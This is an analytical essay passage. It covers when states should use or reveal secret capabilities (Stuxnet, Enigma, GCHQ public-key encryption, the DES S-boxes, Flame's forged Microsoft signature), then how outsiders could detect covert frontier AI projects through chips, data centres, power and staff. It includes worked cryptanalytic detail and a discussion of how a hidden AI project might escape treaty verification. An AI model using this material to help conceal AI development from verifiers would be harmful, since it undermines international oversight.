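Axelrod and Iliev reach the opposite verdict on Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Its designers made it damage the machines gradually while the control panel showed nothing unusual, and it went undetected for 17 months. They argue it probably had low persistence because it relied on four separate zero-day exploits. Good stealth, low persistence and high stakes all favoured using it at once.

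Persistence also depends on how many other people are looking for the same flaw. Axelrod and Iliev argue that the growing market in zero-day exploits makes it more likely that someone else will find it and sell it to the target. This gives owners reason to use their exploits sooner, even when less is at stake.

### Applying the model to AI

Neither of Axelrod's papers applies the model to AI, so what follows is an extrapolation. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as the resource. An AI system, unlike a broken cipher, keeps working after exposure, so the resource that can expire is the owner's lead, meaning the ability to do something that rivals can neither match nor block. Persistence is then the chance that the lead survives another year if the owner doesn't use it, and stealth is the chance that it survives if the owner does.

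Suppose a company finds an algorithmic advance that several competitors are also close to finding. Persistence is low, so the company should use the advance at once, even for modest gains. If outsiders can see it doing so, the secret comes out early. A close race between developers would therefore tend to shorten secrecy, even if each would prefer to keep its methods hidden. The company could instead use the advance only for its own research, where outsiders have less to notice. The model implies early use in either case, but early exposure only when stealth is low.

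A company that can use a secret to sell a better product also has reason to use it early. Its stakes are fairly steady, like those of the credit card thieves, so it gains little by waiting for an occasion when more is at stake.

A government with an AI-designed method of disabling a rival's air defences is in a very different position. The method might work only once (low stealth), be hard for anyone else to discover (high persistence), and matter a great deal in a war but hardly at all before one (rare high stakes). All three favour waiting, possibly for years, during which the rival would not see the method used. Axelrod and Iliev warn potential targets not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate, since an attacker may be saving its best resources. Axelrod also suggests that leaders may be too confident in their predictions of an opponent just when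 the stakes become large.

The model assumes that using the resource does not change what it will be worth later. This assumption fits poorly for an AI system that helps build its successor, because an owner who leaves it idle also gives up a better system next year. The model therefore probably understates the case for using such a system early, at least inside the developer.

### Objections to the model

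Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that Axelrod and Iliev define the stakes too vaguely to be measured. They add that leaders in a polarised political setting may regard every situation as high-stakes. A threshold based on stakes would then do little to help them decide when to use a secret.

They also point out that tomorrow's stakes depend on today's, whereas rolls of a die are independent. This matters most in a crisis, which can build over days or weeks. An official who sees a crisis building has a reason to hold the secret back that does not arise with dice. Axelrod and Iliev accept that assuming independence is unsuitable for very short intervals, and Axelrod had already shown in 1979 that a fixed threshold need not be the best policy in a broader class of models.

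Persistence and stealth are hard to estimate too. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that only about 3–5% of the vulnerabilities found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers were independently rediscovered over three years, which would put P close to 1. At that rate, if the flaws were independent, there would be a more than 90% chance that all four of Stuxnet's exploits escaped rediscovery for a year. Yet Axelrod and Iliev rate Stuxnet's persistence as low, and Paulson and Griffin set it at 0.2. A software update can also remove a flaw by accident, but the gap between these estimates and the browser evidence is very large. Estimates for AI would be even less reliable, because there are very few comparable leads in AI to count, compared with hundreds of browser flaws.

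This uncertainty also means that the case studies illustrate the model more than they test it. An analyst who does not know the true values can make almost any early attack look rational, because low persistence, high stealth or high stakes could each explain it. For example, to explain China's everyday computer espionage at moderate stakes, Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected either low persistence or high stealth.

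Paulson and Griffin's most important objection is that the model leaves out losses. They mention the damage to US-German relations after the alleged American bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone came to light. In the basic model, the worst outcome for the owner is losing the resource. Axelrod and Iliev say that an estimate of the gains should include losses, but their worked examples contain only gains. They also say that Stuxnet's planners may have given too little weight to the precedent it would set if the code escaped.

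Paulson and Griffin's own model includes a loss, L, for each period after the target discovers the weapon. They find that when gains and losses are constant, the owner should use the weapon either immediately or never, because conditions won't improve and waiting only delays the benefit and risks losing the weapon. With the values they choose for Stuxnet (a gain of 5, a loss of 2 and stealth of 0.8), immediate use is the better choice. If stealth were 0.4, the total would be negative and the owner should never use the weapon. The basic model never leads to that conclusion, because it contains no penalty for getting caught.

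In their alternative formula, only the first gain depends on whether the weapon survived until deployment, so the later gains and losses count even if the target had already fixed the flaw. Correcting this does not change the now-or-never result for constant gains and losses. Another version lets the gains rise and fall at random, but it picks the best date for each simulated history after the whole history is known, which no real owner could do.

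Stealth also probably changes from one use to the next. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) uses Enigma to introduce a model in which acting too often leads to detection. This is closer to the British experience in the Mediterranean than constant stealth is.

Finally, the model covers one resource used against one target that does not learn or plan. Axelrod and Iliev call for a version in which both sides can attack and adapt. A general AI system would be even harder to model, because its owner could use it in many ways, each with a different risk of exposure.

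### Revealing a secret on purpose

Besides using a secret resource, a state can also gain by letting a rival know about it, because a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) compare this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine to deter an American attack but has not yet told the Americans about it.

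Green and Long say a government should consider how unique a capability is, as well as how easily the adversary could counter it, since a state with several ways of doing the same thing can lose one with less harm. According to East German intelligence, an American programme of the early 1980s called CANOPY WING was meant to disrupt Soviet military command systems. It was hard to replace and seemed easy to counter, so the United States had strong reason to hide it. But in 1983 the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and the Soviet Union would have found it slow and expensive to change its communications.

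The main evidence for the argument is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines (Long, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, International Security, 2021). In the 1960s the United States kept its ability to track them secret because it thought the ability gave unique warning of war and the Soviets could easily defeat it. A spy ring then revealed it to the Soviets, who built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of the ability, and its admirals discussed it openly in Congress. They were now confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines, and they wanted to convince Moscow that it could not win the competition.

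The contrast between the two periods fits the argument well, but it is only one case. Historians also cannot study secrets that states still keep, so the record probably makes revelation look more common than it is.

Long thinks that revealing a secret capability is most useful in peacetime, because in a major war a state will simply use it, and in a crisis the adversary may back down, fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, are more positive about revealing a capability in a crisis. In their formal model, this can substitute for direct military action, reduce the risk from brinkmanship, or make up for weakness on the battlefield. The two views are compatible if a state can turn a rival's temporary retreat into a lasting settlement.

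A state may also be able to reveal what it can do without revealing how. Green and Long say that the United States apparently did this in the 1980s with stealth aircraft, by letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked while feeding them misleading technical information. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also recommends disclosing an ability while hiding the details behind it. He adds that total secrecy can make a weapon less effective, because forces that never practise with it under realistic conditions may use it badly. The same could be true of an AI system that only a few people have tried.

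Revealing a secret capability can also help a rival build it. Green and Long debate this danger with two of their critics in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020). It is particularly relevant to AI, where merely learning that a method works could encourage a rival to look for it. A government whose lead depends on far more compute could reveal its results at little risk, since a rival would need years to build the same data centres. If the lead depends on one algorithmic advance, a rival might learn where to look even from a demonstration that hides the method.

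## Secret mathematical discoveries and the traces they left

A secret idea can stop being secret even if its owner never uses it or tells anyone, because someone else may think of it too. The history of cryptography includes three well-documented secret mathematical ideas, which their owners used very differently. British intelligence discovered public-key encryption and did almost nothing with it. IBM knew of a powerful attack on ciphers and designed a public cipher to resist it. The makers of the spy software Flame used an unpublished attack to forge a Microsoft signature.

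### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

In the 1960s the British armed forces had to deliver each secret key by hand, guard it and later destroy it, and the cost rose as more units received encryption devices. James Ellis worked on the problem at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency. Like his colleagues, he assumed that sender and receiver had to share a secret.

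Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that a wartime report from the Bell telephone company changed his mind about whether encryption needs a shared key. Its unnamed author proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear the noise, and the two speakers would not have to exchange a key. Ellis concluded that encryption without a shared key might be possible if the receiver took part. He worked out a proof in bed one night and circulated it inside GCHQ in January 1970.

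The proof relied on lookup tables far too large to build, so GCHQ still needed a practical operation that was easy to do but hard to reverse. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had been there for about six weeks, found one in an evening at home. In his scheme, described in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973), the receiver chooses two prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends back the remainder.

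With very small numbers, the receiver might choose the primes P = 3 and Q = 5 and announce their product, N = 15. To send the message 2, the sender calculates 2¹⁵ = 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, and sends the 8. To reverse this, the receiver needs a power that, multiplied by N, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1), which here is 8. That power is 7, since 7 × 15 = 105 is one more than a multiple of 8. The receiver then calculates 8⁷, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 15, the original message. An eavesdropper who could split N into P and Q could also find the power and read the message, but nobody knew a practical way to split N when the primes were very large.

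Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson soon proposed another method, in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974), and later simplified it. Both sides start from a public number x. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ, and the other picks b and sends xᵇ. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret power, so both get xᵃᵇ and can use it as a key. The arithmetic takes place in a finite number system, where recovering a from xᵃ seems to be very hard.

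GCHQ shared the work with its allies but decided not to use it at the time. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says the agency was right to find it too expensive, since the aim had been to save money and the method needed slow, specially built hardware. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. He had also come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove the method was secure.

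Meanwhile, outsiders were working on the same problem. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, wanted people on a computer network to communicate securely without first exchanging keys. They published the general idea in June 1976 and a working method that November. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed in April 1977 with RSA, of which Cocks's scheme is a special case.

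| Idea | Written up inside GCHQ | Published outside | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | Nearly 6½ years |
| A method based on multiplying primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | Nearly 3½ years |
| A method based on repeated powers | January 1974, simplified by August 1976 | November 1976 | Under 3 years |

*Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) includes an estimate of fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the US National Security Agency (NSA), with only elementary textbooks to learn from. Insiders underestimated how close outsiders were to a working method. Bomgardner recounts in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an NSA history, that in July 1976 Ellis thought Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work, but they had a method about a month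 later. By 15 October an NSA official had written that non-secret encryption, GCHQ's name for the idea, was "a 'SECRET' no longer".

The NSA had reason to regret this even though GCHQ was not using the idea, because secrecy had kept strong, convenient encryption from people whose messages the agencies wanted to read. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler predicted that public-key methods would make work harder for the agency's analysts, and that its technical advantage would shrink as outsiders learned more.

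GCHQ kept its part in the discovery secret for another twenty years, but rumours reached Diffie. He met Ellis in a Cheltenham pub in 1982 and asked how he had invented non-secret encryption. "That is what you did," Ellis answered. "Who said I did?" GCHQ acknowledged the work in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. According to Cocks, GCHQ declassified it then because he was due to give a public talk on a new cryptographic idea and expected questions about his earlier work. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

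### Differential cryptanalysis and the DES tables

GCHQ's idea left outsiders almost nothing to study, but IBM built its secret knowledge into a cipher that anyone could examine. That cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), grew out of a bank's request to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM designed it around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977.

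DES scrambles 64 bits of a message at a time, using a 56-bit key and sixteen rounds of the same procedure. Each round combines half of those bits with part of the key and feeds the result into eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The rest of the cipher is simple enough to undo with ordinary algebra, so the security of DES depends heavily on these tables.

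An attacker without the key can't follow one message through all sixteen rounds, because unknown key bits enter in every round. Differential cryptanalysis therefore follows the difference between two messages. DES combines message and key with an operation called exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Suppose six bits of one message are 101100 and the same six bits of another are 011000. They differ in the first, second and fourth places, so their difference is 110100. If the key bits are 010011, the two strings become 111111 and 001011, and their difference is still 110100. Any other key would give the same difference, so the attacker knows what difference enters the S-box without knowing the key.

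The S-box changes the difference, but some output differences are more likely than others. For the first S-box, 32 pairs of inputs have the difference 110100. They produce only eight of the 16 possible output differences, and one of those comes from eight pairs, where an even spread would give two. The attacker can therefore predict that output difference with a one-in-four chance of being right, and carry the prediction into the next round. The chance of being right every time shrinks with each round, so the attacker needs a huge number of message pairs. When a pair comes out with the predicted difference, the attacker can assume the earlier predictions were right too and work out which key bits fit.

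Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. They chose the S-boxes to make the attack as difficult as possible. One rule was that if two inputs to an S-box differed in a single bit, the outputs had to differ in at least two. This spread the difference across more S-boxes, and each extra S-box cut the attacker's chance of success by a factor of at least four.

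The best pattern left to an attacker survives two rounds with a probability of about 1 in 234. To cover the twelve rounds the attack requires, the pattern must succeed six times in a row, which happens about once in 1.6 × 10¹⁴ attempts. The attacker would need a machine holding the secret key to encrypt roughly that many messages of the attacker's choosing, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

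IBM published the tables but not the reasons for their design. According to Coppersmith, IBM decided after discussions with the NSA that explaining the design would reveal the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and so weaken America's lead in cryptography.

Outsiders soon noticed that the tables were not random. At a September 1976 workshop described by Branstad and colleagues, N. J. A. Sloane of Bell Labs remarked that the S-boxes looked constructed. IBM's Walter Tuchman agreed. He said that the structure made the cipher stronger and that the NSA had asked IBM not to disclose the principles behind it. John Scantlin, whose company Lexar wanted to use DES for large money transfers, feared that the tables concealed a trap door, a deliberate weakness known only to insiders. He said that the further Lexar's analysis went, "the more uneasy we become". Hellman argued that the NSA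 had an interest in imposing a weak cipher.

Most of the participants eventually accepted IBM's explanation, but the suspicion lasted for years, and one purpose of Coppersmith's 1994 paper was to dispel it. The tables did contain a trace of secret knowledge, but a hidden weakness was about as likely as a hidden defence to produce an odd structure, and some of the structure could have come from the need to fit the cipher on a chip. Outsiders could infer from the tables that the designers had followed undisclosed rules, which Tuchman had already admitted, but not what the rules were for.

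Lexar came close to finding the attack. Its analysts found that changing one input bit, or the two middle bits together, always changed at least two output bits. In written comments that Branstad and colleagues printed in 1977, the NSA confirmed that both properties were design criteria. They match two of the rules Coppersmith explained seventeen years later. Outsiders therefore knew part of the defence and knew it was deliberate, but still did not publicly identify the attack.

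Some critics wanted IBM to replace the tables with random ones, which would probably have weakened DES. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) found that almost any change to the structure of DES produced a much weaker cipher.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the method in 1988 and published it in a series of papers from 1990. They credit FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, with motivating their first version of the attack. An earlier attack had already broken FEAL's original four-round version using between 100 and 10,000 chosen messages. Besides protecting DES, IBM's precautions may therefore have helped keep the method secret, because the attack worked badly on the cipher that researchers studied most.

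Shortly before their book went to press, Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir that IBM had known of the attack for 18 years. He would not say whether it was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew. The designers had not anticipated everything. After the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed another attack, linear cryptanalysis, Coppersmith acknowledged that a stricter rule for the S-boxes would have made DES more resistant to it. As far as he could remember, IBM had not used that rule.

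### Flame's forged signature

Flame's makers used their secret to attack other people's computers, which left much more specific evidence. Flame recorded keystrokes, Skype conversations, screen contents and sound from microphones, mostly in the Middle East and especially in Iran. The security company Kaspersky Lab, the university lab CrySyS in Budapest and Iran's computer emergency team announced its discovery in May 2012. Kaspersky thought Flame had been active since at least 2010, while CrySyS found signs of a version from 2007, so it went unnoticed for between two and five years. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, attributed it to the United States and Israel.

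Flame spread within a local network by posing as Windows Update. Windows installs an update only if it carries a valid digital signature, and a signature covers only a short fingerprint of the file. A hash function computes this fingerprint. The hash function in this case, MD5, reduces a file of any length to 128 bits. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share one. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision, and a signature on one is also valid for the other.

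Finding an MD5 collision, two files with the same hash, takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts by trial and error. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published a much faster method, but the two files could differ only in a stretch of random-looking data. In 2007 Marc Stevens and two colleagues removed this restriction with a method that starts from two quite different texts and calculates extra blocks of data that give both the same hash.

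Flame's makers used a variant of this second method. They prepared two certificates, digital documents that set out what their holder may sign. The first looked harmless, and Microsoft's licensing service would sign it. The second let its holder sign Windows software. Because both had the same MD5 fingerprint, the makers could copy Microsoft's signature from the first to the second. Microsoft had been moving away from MD5 since at least 2008 but had overlooked its licensing service.

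Investigators had only the malicious certificate, as nobody had found its harmless twin. Stevens (2013), in *Counter-Cryptanalysis*, explains how he could nevertheless show that a twin had existed. Only a small number of differences between two files are known to lead to a practical collision. All published attacks also pass through a point partway through the calculation at which the two files' intermediate results are either identical or differ in one simple way. The test therefore goes as follows:

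1. Take one block of the suspect file and calculate its hash, noting the intermediate results.
2. Guess one of the known differences and apply it, to get the corresponding block of the missing file.
3. Start from the point where the two calculations should nearly agree, and run the missing file's calculation backwards to its beginning and forwards to its end.
4. Check whether both blocks finish with the same value. If they do, someone built the file with a collision attack.

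Stevens had 222 combinations to try, so the test takes about 224 times as much work as computing the hash once. The chance that it flags an innocent block is around 222 in 2¹²⁸, which is practically zero. The program took 0.03 seconds to find four successive blocks from a collision attack in Flame's certificate. Unlike the odd structure of the DES tables, this result had no plausible innocent explanation.

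The recovered blocks also showed that nobody had published the attack. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, reconstructed much of it from that single certificate. They found that the first pair of blocks removed part of the difference between the files and the second pair removed the rest. Their best estimate is that the attack required 2⁴⁹·³ MD5 calculations, or about 40,000 hours on one processor core. An academic group could manage this in three days with about 560 cores, although the makers probably needed many attempts to obtain a usable certificate.

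When Stevens first analysed the attack in June 2012, his employer, the Dutch research institute CWI, announced that the attack had required "world-class cryptanalysis". In their later reconstruction, Fillinger and Stevens agree that the makers needed considerable expertise, but they found "no indications at all of superior techniques". The best published attack needed about 2⁴⁴·⁵⁵ calculations. They estimate that Flame's needed nearly thirty times as many, though it may have run well on large numbers of processors in parallel.

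One certificate cannot rule out that its makers knew a better method than the one they used. Fillinger and Stevens doubt that the makers held one back, because nobody had publicly described a way to recover an attack from its output, so they had little reason to hide their best work. If they had worried about revealing their method, they could have used the free collision-attack software that Stevens's group had released in June 2009.

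That release came before the forgery, which probably dates from February 2010, when the certificate became valid. By then any skilled attacker could have produced a suitable collision with public tools. Flame's makers therefore gained less from their unpublished mathematics than from knowing that Microsoft's licensing service still accepted MD5. They lost this advantage on 3 June 2012, six days after the announcement of Flame, when Microsoft made Windows distrust the certificates involved.

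Stevens says that his approach seems impossible against passive attacks on encryption, but that an attacker who feeds a system specially constructed data may leave anomalies in it. This supports the claim that active use leaves traces, but somebody has to look for those traces before they expose anyone. Stevens's test program, which dated from 2008, could have flagged either certificate in a fraction of a second, but he ran it only after other investigators had found Flame by other means.

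### How the secrets ended

| Secret | Use | How outsiders learned the method | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | Hardly any | Rediscovery | About 3 to 6 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Strengthening a public cipher | Rediscovery, prompted by a different cipher | About 16 years |
| Flame's collision attack | Forging a signature | Analysis of captured software | About 2 years after the forgery |

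The published DES tables raised suspicion for years but did not reveal the attack. Investigators learned much more from a captured tool, partly because they already understood collision attacks and could recognise a new variant. The outsiders who studied the S-boxes in 1976 had no comparable published theory to apply. How much outsiders can learn about a secret method therefore depends on how much they already know about the field.

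Rediscovery is harder to prevent, however carefully the owner uses the secret. Few people were looking for GCHQ's idea, yet others found it within a few years, probably because anyone building a large computer network would run into the same problem of distributing keys.

These cases may overstate how fast and certain rediscovery is, since the record leaves out secrets that were never exposed. Rediscovery also doesn't reveal who had the method first. Diffie and Hellman's readers learned how to agree on a secret key over a public channel, but not that GCHQ had already found a way to do it. A government that reads about a new AI method in a journal would not know whether a rival had already been using it for years.

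## What building a frontier AI system shows to outsiders

Clifford Cocks worked out his cipher in one evening at home and left nothing outside GCHQ for anyone to notice. Nobody can build a frontier AI system that way, because training one takes buildings full of chips. As of late November 2026, the largest known AI data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2's computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch puts the data centre's processing power at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 AI chip that analysts use to compare different chips.

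Outsiders can hardly miss a site that size, but they will find it much harder to work out what its owner does inside or how capable the resulting system is.

A developer needs chips, buildings, electricity, cooling, money and staff, and each is visible to different people. The delays in this table are rough judgements based on the cases that follow.

| Input | Who could see it | How | Likely delay |
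|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers, export officials, journalists | Sales records, tracking devices, informants | Months to years if smuggled |
| Buildings | Satellite analysts, neighbours | Photographs, planning permits | Days to months, once someone is watching the site |
| Electricity | Utilities, local officials, neighbours | New substations and generators, permits | Often none, since the equipment comes before the chips |
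| Cooling | Satellite analysts | Counting fans and cooling towers | Weeks to months |
| Money | Investors, analysts | Company accounts, procurement notices | About a quarter for companies, possibly never for a secret state budget |
| Staff | Colleagues, recruiters, spies | Hiring, interviews, leaks | Unpredictable |

### Following the chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Analysts can also estimate the world total from public information. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes a January 2026 count based on financial reports and analysts' estimates.

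Outsiders find it harder to tell where the chips went. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives smugglers good reason to hide their shipments. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first adds up alleged diversions from legitimate suppliers and allows for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of Chinese grey-market dealers by their likely sales. The combined estimate is that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000, and Epoch considers detection rates anywhere from 10% to 80% plausible.

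Some shipments become public within about a year. US prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 through a scheme involving employees of the manufacturer Supermicro, and the indictment was public by April 2026. American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*, but buyers in China expect the devices and search for them.

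*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* nevertheless recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, and a developer might split one training run across many sites, leaving no single large building to find. Inspectors might then have to watch fairly small sites too, since groups of about 5,000 chips could each do part of the work.

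### Buildings, electricity and cooling

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains what analysts look for in satellite images. A large data centre usually has a big, flat-roofed hall, electrical substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with large round fans. Anyone can buy the images, from about $15 per square kilometre.

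Satellite pictures can show that a company has overstated its progress. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. But pictures can be hard to interpret without an announcement. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, the site contained two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which could have been for almost any kind of building project.

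Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the growth of a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia building by building. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. One clue was a coloured blur on the cooling fans, which appears when the blades are turning because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Another building did not seem fully operational in March 2026 but was in May, so its start date is uncertain by about two months. Epoch can only estimate which chips are inside.

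Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting the cooling equipment or, if it knows the type and number of chips, by multiplying the number by the power each one needs. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says the results are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For the original Colossus site in Memphis, the cooling equipment implied 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. These estimates are accurate enough to recognise a giant site, but the power used by a few tens of thousands of extra chips could fall within the margin of error.

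Neighbours can also notice a large AI site. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 by April 2025. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. Residents of a closed military town would have less chance to complain.

Longer waits for electrical equipment might also point to a hidden build-up. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that waits for Chinese generators and transformers will "lengthen mysteriously" as China diverts the equipment to its own projects. This would be weak evidence, because a worldwide building boom would also lengthen the waits.

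Finding an unknown site is much harder than watching a known one. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite pictures poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that starts largely from company announcements, news and social media. Even though owners are mostly open about their sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Sites under 100 MW are especially easy to miss. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more, since they have better satellites and can intercept communications, but Epoch's record is little evidence of how well anyone could find a site its owner was trying to hide.

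### Money and staff

AI spending is very large and mostly visible to the public. According to Quartz (2026), capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, with $600 billion to $700 billion projected for 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US economic output. Epoch AI calculates that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% at its peak, a share equal to about $122 billion today.

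Those sums make it hard to hide a project as large as the whole industry, but easier to hide a smaller one. Company accounts show how much a firm spent on data centres, but not what it ran on the chips. A state budget can be even less informative. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, use military procurement documents to study what AI technology China's armed forces want. But a government does not have to publish such documents for its most secret work.

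Staff could be the most revealing input, because they may know what the system can do as well as where it is. Rivals can watch for unusual hiring or try to recruit an insider. Strict secrecy might itself attract attention. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes limits on researchers' travel and communication among the measures needed against the most capable spies. Colleagues elsewhere might notice if well-known researchers suddenly stopped attending conferences.

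### What outsiders can learn about a known site

The same chips can serve customers, train a model or run research experiments, so finding a site does not reveal its purpose. Epoch AI says on its website, as quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre might not show who uses it, because AI companies rent computing power from cloud firms and sometimes keep the arrangement secret. Epoch's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a Chinese site with about 123,000 H100-equivalents and says ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

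Insiders can reveal the purpose of a computing site, which a photograph cannot show. TechNode (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and had no current plans to use them for training. Outsiders heard about the intended purpose before the installation existed, but DeepSeek could change its plans without altering the building.

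Studies of how countries might check compliance with an AI treaty also treat these as separate problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accounting for all work done at known data centres from making sure nobody has hidden ones. It proposes six main methods, each of which could in principle work alone. The last column of the table is an inference from how the methods work.

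| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | Needs the other side's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Shows the most about how the owner uses the chips | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers may be untrustworthy | Yes |
| Devices that copy data passing between chips | Could work with existing chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware | Yes |
| Sensors, such as power meters, with checks on sample calculations | Could work with existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and needs separate trusted computers | Yes |
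| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Usually |
| Staff interviews | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully | Yes |
| National intelligence | A country may be able to do it alone | Unclear effectiveness, and other countries cannot easily check the findings | No |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures and public information only as supplements to these methods. The methods that would reveal most about the work inside a data centre require its owner to let inspectors install or examine equipment, and an owner hiding an AI lead would refuse. The refusal might arouse suspicion if a treaty were in force, but would otherwise be normal.

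*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic about whistleblowers and interviews, which it expects to be effective. It doubts that inspectors could identify a training run from power use alone if a well-resourced state tried to deceive them. A more promising option is to limit the data connections between groups of chips, so that they can answer users' requests but can't efficiently train a large model together. This too requires access to the site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts' estimates for building checks into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

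A developer can therefore make a major advance at a publicly known site. Suppose its researchers find a training method that needs a tenth of the usual compute. They could test it on part of the site while the rest served customers, and neither the building nor its electricity bill would have to change.

### How better methods shrink the footprint

Algorithmic advances also reduce the size of the site a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If a task first needs an amount of compute C₀, then after t months it needs:

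C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

After two years, or three halvings, the same result takes one eighth of the compute. If a task needed the whole of Colossus 2 today, at this rate it would need less than 100 MW in about 29 months, even without better chips. It would then fit in the kind of site that Epoch often misses.

The rate is a historical average and may not describe current progress. It covers a period that ended before developers began using a lot of extra compute for reasoning, and it combines many advances, most of which researchers published. A single secret advance could save much more or much less compute than the average. If compute needs halved every four months instead of eight, they would fall to one sixty-fourth of their starting level in two years.

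However, the formula describes what a developer needs to match an old result, and the best systems improve in the meantime. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used to train frontier systems roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, or quadrupled each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the gain from better methods at roughly threefold a year. Together, these trends multiply frontier developers' effective compute by about 12 each year.

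A hidden project with one twelfth of the frontier's compute would therefore be about a year behind, assuming its methods were equally good. More generally, if the frontier has R times as much compute, the hidden project lags by about log(R)/log(12) years. To catch up at once, it would need a method R times more efficient than its rivals' method. A public advance would not help, because rivals with more chips could use it too.

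### The covert project in "AI 2040: Plan A"

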